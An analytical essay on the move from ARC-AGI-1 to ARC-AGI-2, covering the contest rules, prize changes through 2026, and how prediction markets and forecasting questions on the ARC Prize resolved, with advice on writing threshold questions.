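On 24 March 2025, three months after o3-preview passed 85%, ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and announced that it had replaced the ARC-AGI-1 dataset "going forward". The Grand Prize now used the new puzzles, but the grid format, the two attempts and the 85% threshold stayed the same. Traders still held shares in questions about "the private set" and "the Grand Prize", so whoever resolved those questions had to decide whether the terms now referred to ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2.

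### Why ARC Prize replaced the puzzles

According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the organisers began work on a new version in late 2021, long before o3. When ARC Prize (2024) named the winners of the 2024 contest, shortly before o3's scores came out, it announced the new version for the following year and admitted that the old private set was "not perfect".

Too many of ARC-AGI-1's puzzles could be solved by brute-force search. Entrants in the 2020 contest had together solved 49 of its 100 puzzles. A later system that solved those 49 by search would need only 36 of the other 51 to reach the winning threshold of 85%, so more than half of its score could come from a method the organisers did not regard as reasoning.

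The private set had also stayed the same through four contests, so entrants could tune their systems to it. The organisers suspected that the public, semi-private and private sets were not equally hard for people, but they had no good way to check because only two people had taken the private puzzles under their supervision. Both came close to a perfect score, which suggested that the benchmark also couldn't measure the upper range of human ability.

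### What makes the new puzzles harder

In most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles a single transformation turns the input into the output, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 combines rules, and its designers concentrated on four ways of doing so:

| What the solver has to handle | Example |
|---|---|
| Several rules at once | crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape |
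| Steps that depend on earlier steps | place objects one after another, with each position depending on the last |
| A rule that changes with context | stack shapes on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outline |
| Symbols defined inside the puzzle | colour each shape using a key that links its number of holes to a colour |

A contextual version of the falling-blocks puzzle might have a coloured cell in one corner that makes the blocks rise instead. Additions like this lengthen the program a search has to find, which makes brute force much slower. ARC Prize also removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle an entrant had solved in 2020.

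ARC Prize found that reasoning models did well on puzzles with only one or a few global rules. On puzzles with symbols, the models checked for symmetry and mirrored patterns but did not treat the symbols as standing for something.

### The human study and the three matched sets

To measure how hard the new puzzles were, ARC Prize paid members of the public to try them, mostly at a venue in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, and the median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Participants' occupations, programming skills and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship to how well they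 did.

Many of these puzzles never reached the final benchmark. A candidate went forward only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two tries, and reviewers removed puzzles that a single program could probably solve together. For the puzzles that remained, ARC Prize published several human figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |
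| People who solved a given test input, on average | 75% |
| Puzzles that a participant solved, on average | 66% |
| Average of the human panel, as announced at the launch | 60% |

ARC Prize dropped the puzzles that too few people solved, so the 100% figure would be the same however hard the puzzles were. It does not mean that any one person came close to a perfect score. The study continued for two months after the launch, which may explain why the 60% later became 66%. By either figure, the average participant scored well below the 85% threshold.

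ARC Prize used the results to sort the puzzles into three evaluation sets of 120 each, with average human accuracy differing by only one percentage point between them. It wrote that scores on the three sets should, in principle, be directly comparable unless a system had overfitted.

The two sets' true difficulties could be several points apart, even though the measured ones are within a point of each other. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. If five people attempted each puzzle and 75% of attempts succeeded, the standard error would be about 1.8 points for the average of a 120-puzzle set and about 2.5 points for the difference between two such sets.

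Equal difficulty for people also does not guarantee equal difficulty for AI. ARC Prize put newly written puzzles mainly in the hidden sets and left previously published ones, which a model may have been trained on, in the public set.

The counting rule also matters more for ARC-AGI-2. Of the candidate puzzles, 32% had more than one test input, compared with about 4% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. If the final sets resemble the candidates, scoring by test outputs and scoring by whole puzzles can give noticeably different results near 85%.

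### How far scores fell

The change put every existing system back near zero. These are the semi-private scores in *ARC-AGI-2*:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, winners in 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini, high | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| icecuber, winner in 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |

When ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, it gave the medium setting's score more precisely as 2.9%, equivalent to three and a half puzzles out of 120. The test cost $2.52 per puzzle.

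The order of the systems in the last column means little, because the organisers regard scores below 5% as noise. For example, the launch announcement had listed o3-mini's high setting at 0.0%, but the paper lists it at 3.0%.

ARC Prize only estimated o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-2, using puzzles it had carried over from ARC-AGI-1. It expected about 4% at the low setting and perhaps 15% to 20% at the high setting, which would cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. By that estimate, o3-preview, the only system that had passed 85% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1, would have fallen at least 65 points short of that mark on ARC-AGI-2.

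### The rules of the 2025 contest

The organisers changed the contest along with the puzzles. The table draws on the rules that ARC Prize published for 2025:

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private evaluation set | 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 | 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 |
| Scores shown during the contest | private set | semi-private set |
| Private scores | throughout the contest | once, after the deadline |
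| Deadline for publishing code | before receiving prize money | before seeing the private score |
| Grand Prize | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Threshold | 85% | 85% |

When a contest shows teams their private scores, they can benefit from luck as well as deliberate tuning. Suppose a team submits 100 variants of a system, each with a true solve rate of 50%. A score on 100 puzzles has a standard error of five points, so if the variants' results were independent, the best would score about 62% on average. Real variants mostly solve the same puzzles, so the gain is smaller, but a team that keeps its best score still overstates what its system can do. From 2025, teams could choose among variants only by their semi-private scores, and the final ranking came from puzzles on which teams had received no feedback.

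The new publication rule was aimed at cases like MindsAI's in 2024. A team now had to release its work under a public-domain licence before it knew whether it had won. Any outside code it used needed a licence that allowed sharing.

These rules also delayed the answer to any question about the contest. Entries closed on 3 November 2025, and the organisers scheduled the winners' announcement for 5 December. A forecasting question with a deadline between those dates would have closed after the last team submitted but before any private scores were public.

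### Pfau's market on the Grand Prize

While the ARC Prize still used ARC-AGI-1, Jacob Pfau created the Manifold market on whether anyone would claim the Grand Prize by the end of 2025. The description required at least 85% on "Chollet's abstraction and reasoning corpus, private set". Pfau added that if the organisers changed the prize's requirements in 2025, "this question will not change" and the threshold would remain at 85%.

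Pfau anticipated a change, though perhaps not this one. The clause covers organisers lowering the threshold to 80% or raising it to 95%, but ARC Prize kept the threshold and changed the puzzles. Like ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 is a version of Chollet's corpus and has a private set, so the description could fit either.

The market's title later gained the words "(v1, 2024 dataset)". This settled which puzzles counted but left another difficulty, because the contest no longer scored entries on those puzzles and nobody could win a prize for solving them. Was a score enough, or did somebody have to claim the money? Three readings were possible over the life of the market:

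| Reading | What YES required | Position at the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score on the old puzzles | 85% on ARC-AGI-1's private set, with or without a prize | best contest score 55.5%, from 2024 | NO |
| A prize for the old puzzles | a Grand Prize won with that score | no contest offered one | NO |
| A score on the new puzzles | 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set | best contest score 24.03% | NO |

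In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that the Grand Prize remained unclaimed. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 that month, but this does not affect the resolution because the score came from the semi-private set. The market should therefore resolve NO under all three readings.

Traders in the comments argued mostly about the pace of progress. One bought YES and cited the MIT team's paper, in which a combined system reached 61.9% on the public puzzles and matched the average human score. That was weak evidence for a question about the private set, because the joint MIT and Cornell system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set. Another trader, asked why they expected 85% when the best systems were at 30%, pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI and called their view "Vibes based for the most part".

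When ARC-AGI-2 came up, one trader hoped the organisers had warned entrants in the fine print, because otherwise the switch felt "really unfair to the people who have put a lot of work into solutions". Entrants did have some notice, since the organisers had announced the new version in December 2024. The comment didn't mention the problem for traders, whose positions bought on one set of puzzles might be settled on another. The market stood at 49% after the comment was posted, with the old title still in place.

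A second Manifold market had the same deadline. The background text of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* describes the prize as one for 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Three undated lists of related markets, shown beside Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, give prices for both:

| Title of Pfau's market | Pfau's market | Second market |
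|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 53% |
| With "v1, 2024 dataset" | 20% | 12% |
| The same, in a later list | 7% | 5% |

If YES required a prize for the old puzzles, Pfau's market should have had the lower price of the two after the change, because no contest could pay out on ARC-AGI-1. It had the higher price in both later lists. It seems that some traders either thought a score alone might count or hadn't noticed that the contest had moved to ARC-AGI-2. These are play-money prices, and the final gap was only two points, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

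The 20% probability was hard to justify in any case. To reach it, a trader who gave even odds that a score alone would count also had to assume a 40% chance that someone would score 85% on the old private set by the end of the year. The systems closest to 85% depended on commercial models, which can't run on that set.

### Freezing, following or annulling

Whoever resolves a question about a replaced benchmark can keep the old version, switch to the successor or cancel the question. All the readings of Pfau's market happened to give the same answer, so the choice is easier to judge with two events that did not happen:

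| Event by the end of 2025 | Keep ARC-AGI-1 | Switch to ARC-AGI-2 | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team reaches 85% on either private set (the actual result) | NO | NO | N/A |
| An open system scores 86% on ARC-AGI-1's private set, but no prize exists for it | YES if a score is enough, otherwise NO | NO | N/A |
| A team wins the Grand Prize with 86% on ARC-AGI-2 | NO | YES | N/A |

Keeping the old version holds traders to the event they bet on and protects them if organisers change the benchmark. It works as long as someone keeps measuring that event. Greenblatt's market also depended on ARC-AGI-1, but the change caused no trouble there because anyone can run the public puzzles and ARC Prize continued to test models on the semi-private ones. Pfau's market depended on 100 puzzles that only the organisers could score, and their contest had stopped using them, so a NO then reflected the contest's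 schedule at least as much as the state of AI.

A freeze gives an awkward result in the last row of the table. A market titled "Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed" would have resolved NO even though newspapers would have reported that a team had won the Grand Prize. The winning system could almost certainly have solved 85% of the older, easier puzzles, but nobody would have run it on them.

Switching to the successor avoids this and keeps the question tied to a live contest with a published result, but it changes what traders are betting on. Somebody who bought YES at 57%, when the best contest entry stood at 55.5%, would have ended up holding a bet on a benchmark where that year's winners scored 3%. They would have lost money without any sudden change in AI to justify it. Pfau had also promised that the question would not change, and traders were entitled to rely on that.

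Cancelling makes sense when nobody can establish whether the condition was met, for example if the organisers had lost or published the private puzzles. Here the condition could be checked, and no qualifying score existed. Cancelling would have given everyone their mana back, which looks neutral, but it would have taken the profits of traders who sold YES at 57% because they correctly thought 85% was too far off.

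Routine cancellation would also distort forecasters' records. Organisers tend to retire a benchmark when AI systems are close to solving it, so cancelling every question on a retired benchmark would remove many of the cases in which progress was fastest. Forecasters who had underestimated AI would lose some of their worst scores. ARC-AGI-1 fits this pattern less well, because its replacement was in preparation years before any system came near 85%.

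Keeping the old version was right for Pfau's market, mainly because the description had promised it. The weakness was that the question tied a fixed set of puzzles to a prize that could move to a new set. If the text had accepted 85% on the original private set or on any harder version that replaced it, a prize won on ARC-AGI-2 would also have counted, though the market would still have resolved NO for 2025.

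### Markets that named a successor

Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* takes the opposite approach. It requires the foundation to award some part of the Grand Prize for a score of at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 "or an officially designated successor", during an official contest. If the organisers publish a new test or change the threshold, the question resolves according to whether "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize" is paid out or there is a binding commitment to pay it.

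A replacement can't leave this market without an event to check. But forecasters now have to predict the organisers' decisions as well as the progress of AI. If a trader thinks a team has a 50% chance of winning on the current puzzles and a 5% chance on a harder successor, and puts the chance of a switch before the deadline at 30%, the forecast is

```
0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37
```

The possible switch costs 13 points, although the trader's view of AI is the same throughout.

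The phrase "officially designated successor" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers the change in March 2025, when the organisers declared that ARC-AGI-2 had replaced ARC-AGI-1. But in 2026 they ran contests on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 at the same time, and a newer version used alongside the old one may or may not count as its successor.

The clause about the label carries a different risk, since organisers can attach a prize's name to something else. Under ARC Prize's 2026 rules for ARC-AGI-2, the "Grand Prize" goes to the best write-up of a solution, and reaching 85% earns a separate bonus. A resolver who followed the label could have had to accept a winner with 60%, even though the primary rule required 85%. Faisal reported that four teams passed 85% on the private set, so resolvers did not have to choose between the two.

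It also matters when such a clause is added. The second market with the January 2026 deadline was already priced at 53% in a list where the market on a 2024 claim was still trading, at 4%. But the second market's background describes the launch of ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, so somebody probably rewrote it after trading began. A trader who buys under a successor clause accepts the risk of a harder test, but one who bought before the rewrite had no such warning in the market's text and had a better case for a refund than anyone in Pfau's market.

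## Telling the prize winner's score from the best score

A question that names the version of the benchmark still has to say whose score counts. The contest excludes commercial models and pays nothing for unpublished code, and in each of its first three years the winner scored lower than some other system that people could fairly have called the best:

| Year | Version | Contest winner | Highest contest score | Best verified score outside the contest |
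|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 27.08%, probably interim | 54% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 91.25% | 95.8% |

The scores outside the contest come from the semi-private set, at about the time ARC Prize announced each year's winners.

### MindsAI and the 2024 winner

*ARC-AGI-2* reports that MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 contest, 55.5%, but kept its code private, so the ARChitects won with 53.5%. ARC Prize included both scores in its announcement, giving 55.5% as the new state of the art, up from 33%, and listing the ARChitects at the top of its table of winners.

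The 2024 question on Good Judgment Open asked for the accuracy of the first prize winner, and the boundary between two of its five ranges fell at 55%, between the two teams' scores. Good Judgment Open gives the crowd's final forecast:

| Range | Final forecast | Team in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 40% | 0% | |
| 40% to 55% | 2% | the ARChitects, the winner |
| 55% to 70% | 94% | MindsAI |
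| 70% to 85% | 3% | |
| 85% or higher | 1% | |

The question resolved to the second range. The contest showed private-set scores throughout, so forecasters could probably see MindsAI in the lead when the question closed on 11 November. By then the main uncertainty was whether the leading team would publish its code, and the question's background text did not mention the publication rule. Forecasters put 94% on the third range. If they took the leaderboard order as final, they were in effect nearly certain that MindsAI would publish.

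One way to calculate the Brier score for a question with several ranges is to add up the squared errors over all of them, so the worst possible score is 2. The crowd's final forecast scores 1.85. A forecaster who gave MindsAI a 70% chance of publishing, and so split the probability 70 to 30 between the two ranges, would still have favoured the wrong range but would have scored 0.98, about half the crowd's score.

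The result also depended on where the question writer drew the boundaries. If one range had run from 50% to 60%, both teams' scores would have fallen within it, and nobody would have needed to know the publication rule.

### The top scores of 5 December 2025

When ARC Prize announced the 2025 winners on 5 December, at least four scores on ARC-AGI-2 could have passed for the top one:

| Meaning of "top score" | System | Set | Score |
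|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the contest | NVARC | private | 24.03% |
| Highest score in a contest table | Giotto.ai | probably semi-private | 27.08% |
| Best verified commercial model | Claude Opus 4.5 | semi-private | 37.6% |
| Best verified system of any kind | Poetiq's, on Gemini 3 Pro | semi-private | 54% |

Poetiq's system puts a commercial model inside a refinement loop, which repeatedly tests a candidate solution and uses the result to improve it. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost per task. Poetiq published its code, but the system depended on Google's closed model and could not run offline. The answer to a question about the best "open-source system" would therefore have been Poetiq's if only the code around the model had to be open, or NVARC's if the model had to be open too.

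NVARC combined test-time training with a method from the Tiny Recursive Model. In test-time training, which the ARChitects had also used to win in 2024, a model trains briefly on a puzzle's demonstration pairs before answering it. The Tiny Recursive Model is a network of only seven million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times. On its own, it scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

NVIDIA correctly reported its researchers' score as 24.03% but described it as a score on the contest's "public leaderboard". ARC Prize lists it as a private-set score, and anyone who took NVIDIA's description literally would have thought it came from the semi-private set. NVIDIA also wrote that the model had outperformed "far larger, more expensive models on the same benchmark". It had outperformed some, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Poetiq's system both had higher verified scores on the day of the award.

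The 27.08% comes from an undated high-score table on ARC Prize's website. The table probably shows interim standings, which were scored on the semi-private set. NVARC isn't in its top five, so the table must predate that team's best entries.

| Team | Undated table | Final private score |
|---|---|---|
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | not among the winners |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
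| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |
| NVARC | not in the top five | 24.03% |

The winners' announcement does not mention Giotto.ai. To drop out of the top five on accuracy alone, the team would have had to fall below 6.53%, losing three quarters of its earlier score. Barbadillo lost almost half, so a fall of that size isn't impossible, but more likely Giotto.ai did not publish its code or was ineligible for some other reason.

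Even the announcement contains two scores for MindsAI, 12.64% in the table of winners and the older 15.42% in a summary of the team's method further down. MindsAI published its code this time and took third place.

Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved NO on the day of the announcement, although the best verified score was 54%. The description tied the market to the submission that received the Top Score Prize. One trader noticed that the title could be read more loosely and asked whether a score of 50% by any AI lab under any conditions would count. Another replied that, as they understood it, only an open-source entry within the contest's $50 compute limit would count. When traders later discussed GPT-5 news, one asked what commercial models had to do with the market.

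The description wrongly gave the Top Score Prize as $75,000. NVARC received $25,000 for first place, and no entry received $75,000. The error could have caused trouble, but it did not affect the outcome because no prize-winning score came near 50%.

### Two disqualification clauses

On 18 July, Good Judgment Open asked two questions about the 2025 contest, with different rules for disqualified entries. The first again asked for the winner's accuracy, and excluded the score of any model that ARC Prize disqualified "for any reason". The second, *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), also excluded disqualified models, unless the only problem was that their makers declined the contest's licensing obligations.

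The exception fits what MindsAI had done the year before. Under the first clause, the 2024 result is the ARChitects' 53.5%. Under the second, MindsAI had the best model, because its only known failing was keeping its code private. The first clause suits questions about the winner's score, which depends on the prize rules, while the second suits questions about a model's quality, which does not.

However, ARC Prize's earlier deadline for publishing code made the exception largely irrelevant in 2025. A team that refused to publish might never have a public score on the private set, so a resolver would have had only its interim score. If that was Giotto.ai's situation, applying the exception would have meant comparing its 27.08% on one hidden set with NVARC's 24.03% on another.

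Both questions resolve the same way whether one uses the prize winner's score or the best score. The two scores are both between 20% and 30%, the range the accuracy question resolved to, and the other question resolved to "Another organization", which covers both teams.

The crowd was much better at predicting the accuracy than at predicting the organisation. It gave 54% to the correct range on the first question, but only 28% to the correct answer, "Another organization", on the second. It gave OpenAI 29%, Google 17%, and Anthropic and xAI 9% each, a total of 64% for four companies whose leading commercial models could not run in an offline contest. A team could have entered with a freely downloadable model from one of these companies, but most forecasters surely weren't thinking of that.

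The mistake was easy to make because the question listed six well-known AI companies as options, linked to ARC Prize's leaderboard, where commercial models appear alongside contest entries, and did not say that the contest was offline. On the 5 December leaderboard, the best commercial model was Anthropic's, while the best system of any kind was Poetiq's, built on a Google model. The best forecaster beat the crowd's typical score by 0.89, a very large margin, so at least one person had probably recognised that the big companies weren't competing.

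It was also unclear whose model a contest entry was. NVARC had fine-tuned, or further trained, a finished model with about four billion parameters. If a team had won with a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, both the team and Meta would have had some claim to be the organisation behind it.

Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) avoided the eligibility problem by using the top score on the contest's public leaderboard on a fixed date, 31 August. A resolver could read the score directly from the leaderboard, and a team's later decision about its code could not change it. The question did not measure who would win, though, because the leaderboard showed semi-private scores and the contest had two months left.

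The median forecast among 124 forecasters was 23.95%, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 22% and 26.7%. The median is within a tenth of a point of NVARC's final score, but this is a coincidence and isn't evidence of skill, because the two numbers refer to different puzzles and dates.

### How the 2026 prize terms changed

ARC Prize opened the 2026 contest on 25 March and planned to make this the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. The 2025 rules required a score of 85% on the private set to unlock the Grand Prize. The 2026 terms no longer tied the prize to that score, but ARC Prize's description of the replacement changed during the year.

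In an early version of the contest page, online by 19 March and apparently a preview, ARC Prize said that because the format was ending, the Grand Prize would go "to the top score", whatever that score was. The first-place team still had to publish its code, give an interview and have an acceptable type of solution. At the launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called the Grand Prize "guaranteed" and promised it to the best open-source solution. By June, ARC Prize had redefined the Grand Prize as an award for the best written account of a solution.

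| | Preview, 19 March | Rules in June |
|---|---|---|
| What wins the Grand Prize | the top score | the best-rated solution write-up |
| Main award | $425,000 for first place | $275,000 for the Grand Prize |
| Prizes for ranking by score | $500,000 for five places, including the main award | $275,000 for eight places |
| Bonus for 85% on the private set | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $700,000 |

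Under the June rules, the Grand Prize goes to the "highest scoring Solution Writeup". That score is the average of six ratings, each from 0 to 5, so a team could have solved the most puzzles and still lost the Grand Prize to a better-documented entry.

In both versions, ARC Prize said it intended to roll the bonus over to 2027 if nobody earned it. This is hard to reconcile with the preview's statement that the format was in its final year. A forecaster could not have been sure whether there would be a 2027 contest on ARC-AGI-2.

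### The results of 4 December 2026

Faisal reported that Yi-Chia Chen, whose 91.25% was the highest score among the four teams above 85%, competed under the name Fields Model. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reported that Chen had won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

On a set of 120 puzzles, a score of 91.25% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chen's score beat the threshold by 6.25 points, more than twice that error, so it is less likely to be due to a lucky set of puzzles than a narrow pass would be.

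Faisal wrote that a score of 85% had unlocked the Grand Prize. That matches the 2025 rules but not those of 2026. The reported sums fit the June terms better:

```
first place by score                         $75,000
Grand Prize                                 $275,000
quarter of the $150,000 bonus                $37,500
second place in the ARC-AGI-3 contest        $15,000

--------
total                                       $402,500
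```

Faisal put Chen's winnings at roughly $450,000 from the score and paper tracks, so a paper award of almost $50,000 would explain the difference. The calculation assumes the four teams split the bonus equally. Without the Grand Prize, the sum would be only $127,500, and paper awards would have to supply more than $320,000, which is unlikely because another team won the paper track.

The bonus also shows why a question should rely as little as possible on detailed rules that the organisers can change. Under the rules, the $150,000 was for "the first eligible solution" to reach 85%, but four teams shared it. "First" had no obvious meaning because ARC Prize released the private scores together after the deadline. The general rules also let ARC Prize give more or fewer awards than planned, at its "sole discretion". A market on which team would win the bonus would have needed a rule for splitting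 the payout.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a leading entry, a system that ran offline on four L4 GPUs for 12 hours. Contestants had the same hardware and time in 2025, so the winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year without more powerful machines.

In Frieder's system, several AI agents work separately on each puzzle. Each writes a program to turn the inputs into the outputs, tests it on the demonstration pairs and changes it if it fails. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The agents all use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, about 44 times as many as NVARC's model had.

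At the usual 16 bits per parameter, such a model would take 352 gigabytes, but the four L4 GPUs in a contest machine have only 96 gigabytes in total. To make the model fit, Frieder removed some of its "experts", smaller networks of which only a few are active at a time, and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. Frieder then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. At three bits each, even the full 176 billion parameters would take only 66 gigabytes.

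Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, with no single decisive component. That sounds more like engineering than the new scientific ideas the organisers had been waiting for, but this is only one entry, and other teams used different approaches. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which would have led the contest a year earlier.

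Frieder's best ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 87.22%, also on the public leaderboard. That score alone does not place it among the four teams above 85%, because the final ranking used different puzzles. If the two hidden sets are equally hard, such an entry would have a roughly 30% risk of scoring below 85% on the private set by chance alone.

Chen's score was still not the best on ARC-AGI-2. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, all on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, had already reached 92.5%. The gap between GPT-6.2 and Chen's system is about 4.6 points, compared with 30 points between Poetiq's system and NVARC a year before. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so it isn't clear from these scores that GPT-6.2 would beat Chen's system on the same puzzles.

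### Markets on a claim before 2027

Manifold's market on whether anyone would claim the Grand Prize before January 2027 stood at 55% in December 2025, according to an earlier copy of the page. By June 2026 it had fallen to 45%. Chen's result meets both the score and award conditions, so the market should resolve YES.

A trader who bet on NO about eight months before the deadline put the chance of YES at 12%. The trader commented on Manifold that the best contest score was 24%, 61 points short of the threshold, and that even the best commercial model had reached about 77%. These were reasonable grounds for doubt, but open models closed the gap much faster than the contest's history suggested.

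The trader also misread the rules in arguing that the launch of ARC-AGI-3 implied that the organisers expected the older Grand Prize to remain unclaimed. On the day of that launch, ARC Prize announced that it would definitely award the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize in 2026.

The guarantee mattered because, under the market's label clause, a payout of the Grand Prize or a binding commitment to pay it might count after a rule change even if the winner scored below 85%. With a payout almost certain, the chance of YES depended on both the score and the person resolving the market. Combining the trader's own 12% chance of a score of 85% with a 37.5% chance that the resolver would accept a lower one gives 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.375, or 45%, the price in June. Someone who expected the contest to fall short could therefore have found the price fair, as could someone who thought a score of 85% had a 45% chance and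 nothing less would count. An outsider can't tell from the price which of these views traders held.

The guarantee should have raised the price if traders thought a lower score might count. But the price fell between December and June, which suggests that many traders ignored the clause or had not read the new prize terms. This is weak evidence, since these are play-money prices and other news could have moved them.

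### If the Grand Prize had gone to a score below 85%

Suppose the best entry had scored 60% and ARC Prize had paid its makers the Grand Prize as promised. The argument for resolving YES is that the payout would be enough, because the organisers had altered the threshold by removing it from the Grand Prize, and the label clause covers such a change.

Someone arguing for NO could answer that the threshold hadn't changed. ARC Prize still asked entrants to reach 85% and still paid a bonus for doing so, and had only moved the name "Grand Prize" to another award. Under the market's primary rule, the winning submission "must" reach 85%, and the market's background describes the prize as one for the first open-source system to do so. Most people who traded on that basis were probably thinking of the score.

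NO seems the slightly better answer. The label clause makes sense as protection against a new benchmark or target, and switching to a prize with no accuracy target is a different kind of change. But the clause's wording doesn't exclude that change, and a trader who had bought YES after reading the March announcement would have had good reason to complain.

ARC Prize's guarantee was probably not a "binding commitment to pay out", because ARC Prize had reserved the right to issue fewer awards. If it was binding, the market could arguably have resolved YES under this clause on 25 March, before anyone had submitted a winning entry and with the best contest score still at 24%. However, the market's first sentence requires the foundation to award the prize to a team, which also counts against a YES resolution on that date.

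A related Manifold market, *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, has almost the same label clause but no separate rule that the winner must reach 85%. That score appears only as the way the prize is "presently defined". The two markets could therefore have resolved differently on the same award. For contrast, the last column of the table shows a hypothetical 2026 market that resolves on the score alone. Its threshold stays at 85% whatever the organisers do, as in Pfau's earlier market, whose wording is on Manifold.

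| Result of the 2026 contest | Claimed before 2027? | Year of the claim | Did anyone score 85% on the private set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Prize for a system at 91.25% (actual) | YES | 2026 | YES |
| Grand Prize at 60%, nobody above 85% | disputed, probably NO | 2026 | NO |
| Grand Prize at 60% for the best write-up, another team at 86% | disputed | 2026 | YES |

The last row was possible only because the June rules separated the best write-up from the best score. A team with 86% would have earned the bonus, while another team won the Grand Prize. Under the primary rule, the market's resolution would then depend on whether "the winning submission" meant the entry that won the contest or the one that won the Grand Prize.

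The label "Grand Prize" applied to more than one award in 2026. ARC Prize also offered a $700,000 Grand Prize for a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, and nobody won it. On 4 December, a report that the ARC Grand Prize had been won and a report that it remained unclaimed could therefore both have been correct.

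## Writing a threshold question and testing it on known results

Before anyone bets on a question, its writer can apply the draft to results that are already known and check whether it gives the intended answers. Here are three versions of the question about 85%:

- **Bare.** Will an AI system score at least 85% on ARC-AGI before 1 January 2027?
- **Leaderboard with cap.** Before 1 January 2027, will ARC Prize's Verified Leaderboard list a system that scored at least 85% on the semi-private evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, in a run that cost no more than $10,000?
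- **Grand Prize paid.** Before 1 January 2027, will ARC Prize pay the Grand Prize to a team whose system scored at least 85% on the private evaluation set?

The table applies each version to five results, treating each result as if it were the only one.

| Result | Score | Bare | Leaderboard with cap | Grand Prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low | 75.7%, ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | NO | NO, score too low | NO |
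| o3-preview, high | 87.5%, ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | YES | NO, cost too high | NO, not an entry |
| Poetiq, on Gemini 3 Pro | 54%, ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | NO, but open to dispute | NO, score too low | NO, not an entry |
| NVARC | 24.03%, ARC-AGI-2 private | NO | NO, score too low | NO, score too low |
| Fields Model | 91.25%, ARC-AGI-2 private | YES | NO, wrong set | YES |

Only two of these scores are above 85%. Both count under the bare version, neither counts under the leaderboard version, and only Fields Model's counts under the Grand Prize version.

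Chollet's statement on the day of the o3 announcement, which Willison quotes, linked only the 75.7% score to the "$10k compute limit", so someone resolving the leaderboard version of the question could have answered NO that day. Under the bare version, a resolver would have no reason to prefer either score.

Poetiq's 54% clearly resolves to NO, but the company had also reported very high scores on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. The bare question doesn't specify a benchmark version or puzzle set, so someone holding YES shares could have argued that those scores counted.

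The last row shows a mistake in the leaderboard version. Fields Model's system ran on the best-protected puzzles and on cheap hardware, but it fails because its score comes from the private set instead of the semi-private one. Few people asking this question would want that answer. Changing the wording to "the semi-private or private evaluation set" and accepting ARC Prize's contest results as well as its leaderboard would fix the mistake.

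"Pay" is also a poor word choice, because outsiders can't see when the money reaches a winner. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December, but the money could easily not arrive until January. "Announce the award of" would give the resolver a public event to check.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

When ARC Prize tests a commercial model on the grid puzzles, it sends the puzzle and reads back a grid, without using a harness. ARC-AGI-3 needs a harness because a model may make hundreds of moves in a game, and software has to determine what information carries over from one move to the next.

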